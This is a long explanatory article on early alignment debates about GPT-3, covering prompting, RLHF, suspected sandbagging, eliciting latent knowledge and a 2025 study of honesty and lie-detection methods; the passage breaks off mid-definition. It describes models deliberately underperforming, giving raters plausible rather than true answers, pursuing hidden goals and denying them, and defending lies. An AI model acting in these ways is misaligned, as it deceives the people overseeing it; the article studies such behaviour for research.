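# Early writing on aligning GPT-3 and other narrowly superhuman models, 2020–2021

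## What was GPT-3, and who was writing about aligning it?

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. The company OpenAI described it in May 2020 and began giving selected outsiders access that June. AI alignment is the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want. During 2020 and 2021, alignment researchers, writing mostly on two linked web forums, debated whether GPT-3 was already misaligned and sketched experiments on models with more knowledge of a subject than the people supervising them. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known proposal in March 2021.

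### Predicting the next word

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. Its predecessor GPT-2 worked in much the same way but had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, according to the workshop summary *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of web pages down to 570 gigabytes and added books, a smaller set of better web pages, and Wikipedia.

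At every step of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each of the tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, the penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near one and large when p is tiny. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. To produce new text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result.

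That penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. A mistake that people often write incurs a smaller penalty than a correct statement they rarely write. Brown and colleagues worried about a related limit: the objective weights every token equally, regardless of its importance. They suspected that pure prediction would reach its limits at some point, and they named learning the objective from humans and further training by reinforcement learning among the promising next steps.

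### Prompts, good and bad

A user steers a language model with a prompt, the text that the model continues. The simplest prompt is a bare question or instruction, which Brown and colleagues call "zero-shot". A "few-shot" prompt adds worked examples first, typically 10 to 100 of them. Neither kind changes the model's parameters. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly from an instruction alone, 25.3% with one example and 41.5% with many. On TriviaQA, another quiz set, adding many examples raised its score only from 64.3% to 71.2%. Brown and colleagues guessed that examples helped more on WebQuestions because its style was unfamiliar to the model. They left open whether examples in a prompt teach GPT-3 a new task or just help it recognise one from its training.

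The wording of a prompt can matter a great deal. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access, used OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, which contained five sensible questions with straight answers. When Lacker asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 answered that there are three. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the prompt was at fault, since the model was only predicting what the AI in the conversation would be likely to say. Cammarata's version opened by describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two examples of nonsense. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti asked the bonk question with the new prompt and got "yo be real". The model gave the first word of that reply a probability of 36%, compared with 17.5% for the start of another invented answer.

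Sabeti then tested a longer version of the prompt. GPT-3 at first dismissed "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense. Adding two sensible "how" examples fixed this, and GPT-3 then flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. It also replied "yo be real" when Sabeti asked what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Caesar, a question that makes sense even though nobody can answer it. Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that a later prompt built on the same phrase was getting GPT-3 to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. The reworded prompt clearly improved GPT-3's behaviour, but there is some doubt about which ability it elicited.

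Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who spent June 2020 experimenting with GPT-3, wrote that sampling, which means drawing outputs from the model, "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." If some prompt reliably gets the right answer, the model must in some sense have it, but even after a hundred prompts fail, the next might succeed. A reader of the discussion site MetaFilter reposted Gwern's remark on 18 July in the thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020).

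One right answer can be luck when there are few plausible answers to choose from. A tester who applied the rule without limit could also never conclude that a model lacks anything. Before considering that conclusion, Gwern would rule out four common causes of failure: a poor prompt, too little room for context, the splitting of words into tokens (which hides spelling from the model), and unlucky random choices during sampling.

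### Fine-tuning and human feedback

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands for a single task. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, because they wanted to see what it could do without task-specific training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of fine-tuning for tasks where people can recognise a good output more easily than they can write down a rule for one. It usually goes like this:

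1. People look at two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. They do this many thousands of times.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each output a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer A to B rises with the difference r(A) − r(B).
3. The language model writes new outputs and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

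Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgment. A language model optimised strongly against it will find text that scores well but that people don't like. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in 2020 to train models to summarise Reddit posts, an experiment that Cotra later took as a starting point.

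Alignment researchers already had terms for the two places where training can go wrong. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguished outer alignment, making the training signal reward what people actually want, from inner alignment, making the trained model pursue what the signal rewards. In its example of an inner failure, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head competently for the red objects, even though nothing was wrong with the reward.

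GPT-3's outer gap was easy to see, because its training rewarded likely text while its users wanted helpful text. The inner problem was more speculative. Hubinger and colleagues defined it only for models that themselves search for outputs that do well by some internal objective, and they thought it was very poorly understood when training produces such models. RLHF works on the outer problem by replacing the prediction signal with an estimate of what people approve of, so its quality depends on how well those people can judge the output.

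### Who could use it in 2020

OpenAI did not release GPT-3 for download. On 11 June 2020 it opened a private beta of an API that let approved users send a prompt and receive a continuation (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI said that the income would pay for research, that models of this size were too expensive for most people to run, and that it could cut off anyone who misused a hosted model. A separate programme for academics started with a very small group. By September it had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI was giving priority to research on fairness and representation, which probably made it harder for outsiders to get access to study alignment. The API had also received tens of thousands of applications by 22 September (OpenAI, 2020). The waitlist lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI opened registration to developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021).

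Even approved users could do less than the launch announcement suggested. OpenAI advertised training on a customer's own data and learning from human feedback, but Gwern found in mid-June that the API did not yet support fine-tuning. Most people outside OpenAI therefore worked with GPT-3 by writing prompts.

Many people had to write their prompts inside *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure in which the player can type anything. Paying users could play a version called Dragon, which ran on a GPT-3-based model. Sotala (2020), in *GPT-3 space opera*, used a free trial week in July and found the results "scary" because the replies fitted so well so often. But the game was a poor test of GPT-3, as its creator, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned on 2 August. The developers used GPT-2 for the first continuation of any custom prompt, to stop people from using the game as a back door to the API. They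 had also fine-tuned the model on text adventures, blocked certain tokens, and limited its input to about the last 1,000 tokens of the story.

These differences affected results. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Ernest Davis tested a large number of questions on *AI Dungeon*, looking for failures. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 proper, it solved half of them, by Gwern's account. Forum readers knew about the handicap. Under one post, *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a commenter asked how Gwern ranked several outputs to find the best, and guessed that Gwern had access to the real API, which most forum readers lacked. It is therefore worth checking which system a writer was using when reading claims from that summer about what GPT-3 could not do.

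### Alignment research before large models

In 2021, Cotra sorted existing alignment research into three genres. The first, conceptual research, was pen-and-paper work between mathematics and philosophy, and usually looked for a single solution that would work however capable AI became. Cotra's main examples were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and Paul Christiano, who had led the summarisation team at OpenAI. The paper by Hubinger and colleagues also belongs to this genre. The second used games and "gridworlds", tiny simulated worlds made of squares, to create and then try to fix small versions of a problem, such as an agent that collects reward without doing its task. The third, mainstream machine-learning safety, included work on robustness (keeping a model reliable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs) and interpretability (working out what goes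 on inside a network). Its researchers often used fairly large networks, but they had many motives and paid no special attention to models with more knowledge than their users.

Cotra explained the gap by noting that most alignment agendas took shape before about 2019, when researchers still had hardly any access to models that could beat people at tasks without a clear scoring rule, such as giving advice. This seems broadly right, though Cotra was arguing for a new line of work and had reason to draw the contrast sharply. That work had a few forerunners. Brown and colleagues had already pointed to a 2019 paper on learning an objective from humans, and Cotra credited people at OpenAI and DeepMind with similar ideas.

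### Posts instead of papers

Much of this discussion took place on LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site that the same team runs. Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the Alignment Forum's official launch to 29 October 2018. The LessWrong team wrote in *Welcome & FAQ!* that several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the Alignment Forum by its third birthday. Only 50 to 100 members could post there without review. They came from OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and a few university groups, along with their collaborators. Everything on the Alignment Forum appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anyone could reply, and members could promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum.

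A member's post went up at once, with no referee and no required format, and readers then voted on it. A vote takes a second and may only mean that a reader found the post interesting, whereas a referee has to go through the argument and can hold up publication. The site's founders were therefore generous in regarding votes as a form of peer review that would serve a young field better than journals. But an author could publish a hunch, ask for objections and get them from specialists within days, in public and attached to the text. Cotra's proposal asked for disagreement in this way. Some of the July 2020 threads on GPT-3 consist of little more than a pasted transcript, a guess at what it means and a string of replies.

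## Was GPT-3 hiding what it knew?

When GPT-3 gave a bad answer, there were two broad explanations. It might have lacked the knowledge it needed, or it might have had the knowledge and produced something worse anyway, because its training rewarded likely text and not good answers. On 8 July 2020 Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI who posted as abramdemski (2020), asked the Alignment Forum how anyone could tell, in a post called *How "honest" is GPT-3?*

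### Puns about cats

Demski's example was a conversation between Gwern and GPT-3. Gwern asked for a funny story about cats with plenty of puns, and GPT-3 produced one about a cat called Bob who searches Google for funny pictures. When Gwern asked for the best pun in it, GPT-3 picked the line "You didn't eat all my fish, did you?" and wrote that "fish" could be swapped for "cats". Gwern objected that the two words sound nothing alike, and GPT-3 produced a longer explanation of the same kind.

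Demski was struck by how well the warped explanations fitted the warped puns. The explanations may have been related to the process that produced the puns, or GPT-3 may just have been imitating a person explaining a pun, regardless of how it had come up with the line.

The worry behind the question came from Paul Christiano's 2020 essay *Inaccessible Information*. The title refers to things a model has learned about the world that people cannot easily check or extract from it. Christiano described a strategy, labelled "BAD", in which a system uses its understanding of the world to predict which answer people will find plausible and rate highly, and then gives that answer. An honest system would use the same understanding to answer the question. If developers reward answers that human raters like, the two strategies score equally well where the raters can recognise the truth, but BAD scores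 higher where they are mistaken. More training on ratings therefore doesn't push a model towards honesty, and may push it away from honesty.

OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 on ratings, only on imitating text, but Demski thought a lesser version of the same thing might already be happening. There were three possibilities for the puns:

1. GPT-3 is bad at making puns and bad at explaining them, and the two tasks share no knowledge. Its explanations then have nothing to do with its reasons, and it is hardly meaningful to ask whether they are honest.
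2. GPT-3 has one poor understanding of puns and draws on it for both tasks. It explains them honestly, as far as its understanding goes.
3. GPT-3 has a good understanding of what makes a pun funny, and uses it to imitate a person who fails to explain one.

The list runs from the least to the most impressive ability. Demski's default guess was that GPT-3 simply had two unconnected weak skills.

Demski also proposed fine-tuning GPT-3 on puns alone until its puns improved, then talking to it about puns again, if it could still hold a conversation. Better explanations would be evidence that making and explaining puns draw on a shared model of how puns work. This was plausible because GPT-3 has to compress what it learns, and sharing could save room. But a model following the BAD strategy also uses its understanding of the world to answer, so its explanations would improve too. The experiment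 could therefore rule out explanations with no link to the model's reasons, but it could not distinguish an honest explanation from a calculated one. Almost no one outside OpenAI could run it, because the API did not yet support fine-tuning.

An easier check needed only the API. Demski wondered whether GPT-3 could explain other people's puns, and Gwern tried it the same day. The prompt presented a student answering questions about humour and gave three good explanations as examples, including one for a joke about bakery cats that are "always kneading". GPT-3 then had to explain new jokes. Gwern concluded that it "fails abysmally" and "just doesn't understand puns, so it can't interpret them either, honestly or not."

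GPT-3 did slightly better in the transcript than that suggests. One of the jokes was that the television network Adult Swim calls its shops "Brick and Morty". Most of GPT-3's attempts to explain it were confused, but one correctly connected brick-and-mortar shops with the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Another attempt found the grammatical term behind "subordinate Clauses", a joke about Santa's helpers. By Gwern's rule that a good sample proves knowledge, these successes should be some evidence that GPT-3 understood the jokes, but the evidence is weak because they sit among many failures and mostly point at words already in the joke. With a joke about a vulture and its "carrion bag", GPT-3 singled out "carrion" and never mentioned carry-on bags.

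Puns were an unlucky choice of subject because they depend on sound and spelling, which the model's tokens largely obscure. Gwern thought this probably caused the trouble. The result also did little to narrow down Demski's list. Fluent explanations of other people's puns would have suggested that explaining and inventing puns were separate skills, but poor explanations were about equally consistent with separate skills and with a poor understanding of puns that affected both.

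Another reader, Donald Hobson, suggested that GPT-3 might have learned that lines marked as an AI's tend to make little sense, because much of the online text in which a human and an AI take turns came from older, weaker chatbots. Gwern had wondered about this too, but had noticed no difference in the quality of GPT-3's output when a prompt mentioned an AI. Gwern also suspected that fictional AIs, who usually talk as well as the humans around them, outnumber real chatbots in the training data.

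Hobson's suggestion relied on the observation that GPT-3 makes more spelling mistakes when its prompt already contains some, which was easier to interpret than the puns. In a separate exchange, *How do you try to discourage all "deliberate mistakes"?*, one writer called these mistakes intentional. Another answered that a text predictor has no right way to write a sentence, so this is "not a spelling mistake, it's a spelling prediction." The first writer agreed, and took it to show that GPT-3's training objective was misaligned with being as useful as possible. GPT-3 spells well after a clean prompt and badly after a messy one, so we can tell that it has an ability it isn't using without a theory of what goes on inside the model. It is much harder to conclude this about a task that GPT-3 has not visibly managed.

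### A student called John

In July Arthur Breitman used *AI Dungeon* to stage a lesson about balanced parentheses. A string of parentheses is balanced if each opening parenthesis can be paired with a later closing one, with none left over. For example, "( ) ( )" is balanced, but "( ) (" and ") (" are not. The model wrote the lines of the pupil, a character called John, who kept getting it wrong.

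Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, responded in a Twitter thread that this might be the first case of an AI "pretending to be stupider than it is". GPT-3 might be unable to recognise balanced parentheses, or it might be able to with a different prompt. Or something inside it might recognise the pattern correctly and then write John getting it wrong, because a pupil who has said such confused things will probably stay confused. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-3 predicts how the text continues, though people naturally imagine it is trying to make John clever.

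Yudkowsky offered OpenAI $1,000 if it had any way to show definitively whether GPT-3 had "deliberately" sandbagged, meaning performed below its ability, in that particular run. OpenAI could not collect by showing that GPT-3 failed at parentheses like Breitman's under many other prompts, because that would answer the question in a less interesting way.

Yudkowsky expected nobody to claim the money. OpenAI might conceivably have stored the input and the random seed, which fixes the chance choices made during sampling, in which case it could have replayed the run exactly. But a replay would only recover the billions of numbers the network computed. Answering the question would also require interpreting them, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew how. If OpenAI could not claim the money, he advised it to log inputs and seeds so that every run could be reproduced, and to develop ways of seeing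 what goes on inside future systems, which he described as much harder and much more important. He made a related complaint about unreadable networks when commenting on Cotra's draft in March 2021.

### What the replies disputed

On 21 July a LessWrong member copied the thread to the forum, where it drew about forty comments. Beth Barnes found the question odd because GPT-3 obviously wasn't aligned, given that its objective was to imitate text on the internet. Barnes argued that GPT-3 would produce something dumb if the prompt suggested that someone was about to say something dumb, and would "try" to produce something clever if the prompt suggested a clever speaker. According to METR's profile page for Barnes, Barnes worked at OpenAI on checking code-writing models for misalignment before release, and later founded METR, which evaluates AI systems.

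Another participant defended the question because alignment researchers had long predicted that an AI might leave abilities unused because the character it was presenting would not have them, and they might now have observed an example. The participant added that the case would show whether anyone had tools good enough to check for this.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, had reacted much as Barnes had. Shah doubted that the example would persuade anybody, because a machine-learning researcher who had thought about it for an hour would already expect GPT-3 to perform worse than it could. Shah was also 99% confident, conditional on having understood the question, that nobody could tell from the weights whether GPT-3 had the ability and had not used it. Shah noted that Yudkowsky presumably agreed, since Yudkowsky had predicted that no one would collect.

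The main disagreement was about whether the case was news, with little dispute over what OpenAI could measure. Part of it was also about what task GPT-3 had been given. One commenter pointed out that if someone asks for a cartoon and gets one, it isn't notable that the system could have drawn a photorealistic picture. A user who thinks the request is "do this problem" will be misled by a system that has in effect received the request "play a not very bright character who is doing this problem". Breitman similarly said on Twitter that GPT-3 had not pretended to be ignorant. If a prompt announces a definition of "monotreme", the raw model will probably supply one, but if the prompt is a chat with a stoned friend, it will predict that the friend doesn't know.

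This addresses the word "pretending" but doesn't explain how the wrong answer came about. A participant who defended the question compared it to asking how a model that sees a photograph of a face draws the same face from the side. The model may have built something like a three-dimensional representation of the head, or it may have used some other method, and the picture alone doesn't show which. An *AI Dungeon* transcript raised the same puzzle. A character called Holo, asked for 8 + 2 + 8 + 1 + 1, hopefully offers 19, then looks at a screen and reads the correct answer, 20. The model may have had 20 available all along and given Holo a near miss, or it may have guessed twice.

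The more interesting reading requires GPT-3 to keep track of what a character does not know. One participant had tested this with a story about Bob, who pretends to read a French book without knowing any French. A friend in the story asks Bob for a summary, and GPT-3 had to say how Bob would respond. About 20–30% of the continuations were sensible, for instance that Bob would say nothing because he has no idea what the book says. The rest were irrelevant or wrong. Another commenter expected GPT-3 to do this reliably in some situations and not in others, and thought it a mistake to ask whether GPT-3 "has" a theory of mind. If that is right, there may also be no single answer to whether GPT-3 understood parentheses.

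### Trying it out

One reader tried many times to get *AI Dungeon* to balance parentheses. Characters described as mathematicians did no better than others, though they should have if GPT-3 was only playing a stupid character. The game often generated text saying that they had written the correct answer on a blackboard, without showing the answer. The reader then tried things without a personality: a notebook, a calculator that displays "BALANCED" or "UNBALANCED", and a computer running Python. A realistic Python interpreter would reject an unbalanced expression. The simulated one produced some passable syntax but could not distinguish which expressions should run.

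The last attempt had a mathematician writing out examples of balanced strings. After a while the text became an endless row of opening parentheses, apparently because each one made another more likely. The reader had the mathematician interrupt with "this is ridiculous", and the program copied the interruptions for a while before returning to the parentheses. The reader concluded that this looked like plain autocomplete, and accused Yudkowsky of "an outrageously one-sided demand for rigor". Nobody could prove that GPT-3 had not sandbagged, the reader argued, but the evidence gave little reason to think that it had.

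These trials count against the idea that the choice of character was the whole problem. But they are weak evidence about GPT-3, because the game's developers had altered the model so much and the reader mentions using the premium version, the one based on GPT-3, only for the final round. Two people with better access got mixed results. One used their own prompt and saw GPT-3 classify four short strings correctly on the first attempt, which would happen one time in sixteen by guessing. The other found that GPT-3 did badly with bare parentheses but could repair nested expressions such as f(f(f(x))), which look like ordinary code.

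A more systematic test came from a commenter who noticed that GPT-3 gives a probability for any continuation, so nobody has to wait and see which answer it happens to write. The procedure was this:

1. Write one prompt in which a clever person is speaking and another in which a stupid person is.
2. Put the same question to both and write out a right and a wrong answer.
3. Compare how probable GPT-3 makes the right answer under each prompt.
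4. Repeat with harder and harder questions, and plot the difference.

If GPT-3 was sandbagging, the right answer should be notably more probable for the clever character; otherwise, the two probabilities should be similar. The point on the plot where the difference disappears would mark the limit of what GPT-3 can do without writing out its working.

An invented example shows how one might read the result. Suppose the only possible answers are "balanced" and "unbalanced", and half of the test strings are balanced. A character who always says "balanced" then scores 0.50. The table gives the average probability of the right answer in three imaginary cases.

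| Imaginary case (all numbers invented) | Clever character | Stupid character | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 cannot do the task | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3 can do it, but the stupid character's prompt does not bring the ability out | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3 works out the right answer and then writes the wrong one | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The commenter's rule would count a difference of 0.40 as sandbagging, just like one of 0.75. But GPT-3 could score 0.50 by guessing, without ever having checked the string. A score of 0.15 means getting 85% of yes-or-no questions wrong, which doesn't happen by accident, so something in the network must be tracking the right answer, or something closely related to it, in order to avoid it. Another participant had the same idea and suggested looking for a prompt that makes GPT-3 wrong much more often than chance.

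Even a score of 0.15 would not prove that GPT-3 was hiding what it knew, because it could have copied a systematic mistake that real pupils make, such as calling a string balanced whenever it ends with a closing parenthesis. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to choose strings on which the common mistakes do not give the wrong answer. The commenter called the test an easy $1,000 for anybody with API access, which was too hopeful, since only OpenAI could collect and the offer concerned one particular run. Still, the test was much more informative than arguing over transcripts.

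### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano went on to work on the general problem. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of his 2021 post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, describes an obvious first approach, in which people answer many questions, keep the answers they are most confident about, and train an AI system on those. The hope is that the system will also answer honestly when people don't know the answer, but it could equally well learn to give whatever answer a person would give.

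In December 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded that year. The report made the difficulty precise with a hypothetical example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and one of its components, the "predictor", has learned to predict what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the cameras so that they still show a diamond after a thief has taken it. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, since it has to model the tampering to predict the picture. The system's owners want to train a second component, the "reporter", to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

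The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters do equally well on those cases. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's own information about the diamond into words. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that. They disagree when someone has tampered with the cameras, which is when the owners have no correct answers to train on. This is the same choice between honesty and the BAD strategy, except that the owners may also look inside the network.

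In the report, the three then considered one training method after another and looked for a case in which each would still produce the human simulator. One idea was to prefer the reporter that does less computation. But if the predictor's picture of the world is much more complicated than a person's, translating it could take more computation than simulating the person. They found no method that survived every such case. The standard was deliberately severe, because a method can fail in an imagined worst case and still work well on the models that people actually build. Their result therefore left plenty of room for experiments.

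Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt ran one of the first in 2022, for *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They took a yes-or-no question and made two versions, one ending in "yes" and one ending in "no". They fed both to a language model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Then they trained a small probe, which turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, without telling it any correct answers. If the probe gives p₁ to the "yes" version and p₂ to the "no" version, its penalty is

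(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. For example, if the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while if it outputs 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe's answers were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly. They also remained accurate when a prompt encouraged the model to answer wrongly, which is fairly close to John's situation. But the penalty does not test specifically for truth. Any property that holds for exactly one of the two versions satisfies it equally well, including "what the speaker in this text would say". The probe showed that models can carry information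 that their answers leave out, but it could not guarantee that what it had found was the model's own view.

### The honesty tests of 2025

Three years later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared a wide range of such methods. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defined a lie as a statement that the model producing it believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. The paper used five settings in which a model often lies.

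| Setting | What the model does | Why the researchers think it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Says false things because its assigned role calls for them | It answers correctly without the pressure |
| Harm Pressure | Picks wrong answers when the user seems to want to cause harm | It picks the right answers when the question is neutral |
| Password Lock | Does mathematics badly unless the prompt contains a password | It does well with the password |
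| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an encrypted instruction and denies knowing of it | It could not follow the instruction without decoding it |
| Auditing game | Pursues a hidden goal and denies having one | Other prompts can draw out text that suggests knowledge of the goal |

Wang and colleagues allowed the methods to train only on unrelated material, with no labelled examples from these settings, because someone who needs a lie detector usually can't check the answers. The same restriction makes the vault problem hard, and here it was applied to real models.

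Password Lock comes closest to the lesson with John because it has a capable model imitate a less capable one. Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to imitate a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, without a password and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4, with it, so this time the experimenters could bring out the stronger performance themselves. They counted the model as knowing how to solve a problem if it succeeded at least 75% of the time with the password. They counted it as honest on that problem if, after they applied one of their methods, its accuracy without the password was less than 20 percentage points below its accuracy with it. For example, if the model solved a problem 90% of the time with the password, it would count as honest at 75% without it, but not at 60%.

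Wang and colleagues considered whether such a model believes that its wrong answers are wrong. They acknowledged that it might believe the answers are right, or that its beliefs might change so much with the context that the word hardly applies. As evidence that it knew better, they had the model write the user's next message after a wrong solution, and 77% of the time the imaginary user pointed out an error. But the imaginary user also complained about 40% of the correct solutions. If right and wrong solutions were equally common, only about two in three complaints would be justified. The messages are therefore some evidence of knowledge, but very noisy evidence. With a signal like that, it would have been hard to convince a sceptic in 2020 that a model had a hidden ability nobody had built in.

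Without intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time, averaged over the five settings. The best single method, fine-tuning on examples in which the prompt encourages deception but the reply is honest, raised this to 52%. Adding a prompt that told the model to write in an honest-only mode raised it to 65%. The combination reached about 80% or higher in three of the settings. On Password Lock, it recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. Every method worked poorly on the hidden goal, where fine-tuning produced 36% honesty and prompting 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary text or code did clearly worse, so forgetting the learned deception does not fully explain the improvement.

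Lie detection improved less. Showing a model its own statements and asking whether they were true scored 0.82 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Using an honesty-trained copy of the model as the detector raised the average to 0.88. Methods that look at or alter a model's internals did worse than these simple ones, including probes trained to recognise truth, vectors added to the activations to steer the model towards honesty, and random noise meant to disrupt concealment. The noise helped on Password Lock, but generally not elsewhere.

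The result is slightly uncomfortable because the best way to find out whether a model had lied was to ask a version of the same model. Wang and colleagues noted that their models had learned to lie but had not learned to defend the lies consistently, for example when serving as lie detectors. A model that defended its lies in every role might make the method useless, just when one would most want to look inside the model.

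Even the best of these detectors would not have won Yudkowsky's $1,000, because a score of 0.88 is an average over many statements, and he offered the money for a definitive answer about one run.

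## How can misalignment be told apart from lack of ability?

While Yudkowsky's offer went unclaimed, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed a way to sort GPT-3's failures that did not depend on whether the model was pretending. His July 2020 post, *Alignment as a Bottleneck to Usefulness of GPT-3*, separated capability from alignment. Capability is how well the model's text matches realistic human writing. Alignment depends mainly on the prompt, and on whether human writing that began with that prompt would likely contain what the user wants.

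Suppose a user types a sum into GPT-3 and gets a joke about mathematicians. If human texts that begin like this usually go on to a joke, GPT-3 has predicted well, and a more accurate model would produce the joke even more reliably, so the user needs a different prompt. But if the user supplies a page of correct sums and GPT-3 gets the next one wrong, it has predicted badly, and a better model should get it right. Wentworth thought people were solving a small alignment problem when they gave GPT-3 a few examples so that it could "figure out" the request.

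Wentworth expected capability to remain the main limit for the time being. But developers already knew how to improve it with more data and larger models, and they had no comparable method for turning a task into text that a predictor would continue in the right way. Writing such a prompt would also get harder as models passed human level in a subject, because a prompt works by resembling the start of a human text that contains the answer. If nobody knows the answer, no such text exists, and a faithful imitator will produce the sort of thing people write when they don't know. Rohin Shah thought the general point was clearly correct.

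### Just a name for any shortfall?

In a reply, John Maxwell worried that "the alignment problem" could come to mean any gap between the current system and the ideal one. He imagined a program that uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meanings, to sort words by whether people like the things the words name. If the program did badly and longer vectors fixed it, the vectors would have been the bottleneck, but Maxwell could imagine people on the forum calling the poor performance a failure to solve alignment.

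Maxwell also saw GPT-3's dependence on clever prompts as little more than a detail of the API. Maxwell thought OpenAI could probably solve the problem Wentworth described with a few months of dedicated work, by letting users submit pairs of inputs and desired outputs and collecting feedback on the results. Maxwell also asked why anyone should expect the capabilities of a system that imitates people to surpass theirs, if it is so hard to get such a system to do what people cannot.

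Wentworth's definition handles the word vectors fairly well. It doesn't count a failure as an alignment failure if better general predictive power would fix it, so the program with short vectors lacked capability. Wentworth's minimal answer about passing human level was that one model could do many things that different people can do but no single person can, such as translating fluently between a very large number of languages.

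In the dispute about the API, Wentworth argued that the difficulty with human values lies in identifying them within a model, rather than in predicting them. A perfect physical simulation of some people would predict everything they did and would contain their values somewhere, but we would not know which part of it to call "values". Maxwell answered that pointing to a concept inside a network is routine. A network that has learned to tell many animals apart needs few extra examples to learn about koalas, and to Maxwell the difference between koalas and human values seemed to be one of degree. If two concepts fit the examples equally well, the system could ask its users about cases where the concepts differ.

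Wentworth replied that a system trained to predict the label "koala" learns about the process that produces the label, which is slightly different from learning about koalas. If the people labelling the photographs often mistake wombats for koalas, the best predictor of their labels will learn the mistake, and more of their labels will only reinforce it. The labels fully determine a target, but it is the wrong one. Weak systems may still learn the right concept because they can't model the labellers in enough detail, and nobody knew how long that would last. The choice between learning the concept and modelling the labellers is close to the choice between answering honestly and simulating a human's answer.

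Late in the exchange, Wentworth admitted to not distinguishing carefully between methods that might work on a system like GPT-3 and methods that would keep working as systems grew. Much of the disagreement arose because Wentworth cared about GPT-3 mainly as a toy version of the problem that larger systems would pose. Maxwell was largely right about the short term, since OpenAI's later InstructGPT models, fine-tuned on human feedback, spared users most of the search for prompts. But that success doesn't resolve Wentworth's longer-term worry, because a human rating is also a label that somebody produces.

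*Frequent arguments about alignment* treats the search for a perfect prompt as a poor form of training, because it requires trying each candidate on a set of possible inputs. A proper final training step can do better, for example by imitating trusted experts or by optimising the right objective, which is usually hard to measure. On this view, Wentworth's question about the prompt becomes a question about what developers should train the model to do.

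### The Codex definition

Wentworth's distinction was hard to measure because it compared GPT-3 with human writing that nobody had collected. OpenAI's July 2021 paper on Codex, a family of language models fine-tuned on public code from GitHub, gave a definition of misalignment that an experimenter could apply to a model's outputs. The paper informally calls a model misaligned, rather than just incompetent, if it is "capable" of a task we want it to do but "chooses" not to do it.

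Both words in quotation marks needed unpacking, and the paper's appendix did this in two steps. It first gives sufficient conditions for a model to be capable of some task X, even if the capability is latent, which means that the model does not show it by default:

- Somebody can get the model to do X by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it on much less data than its original training used, by altering its internals, or by some other technique that brings out an existing ability without adding a new one.
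- Or there is another task Y that the model can do, and we know that doing Y requires doing X.

A model is then "intent misaligned" if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and two more things are true:

- It is capable of outputting A.
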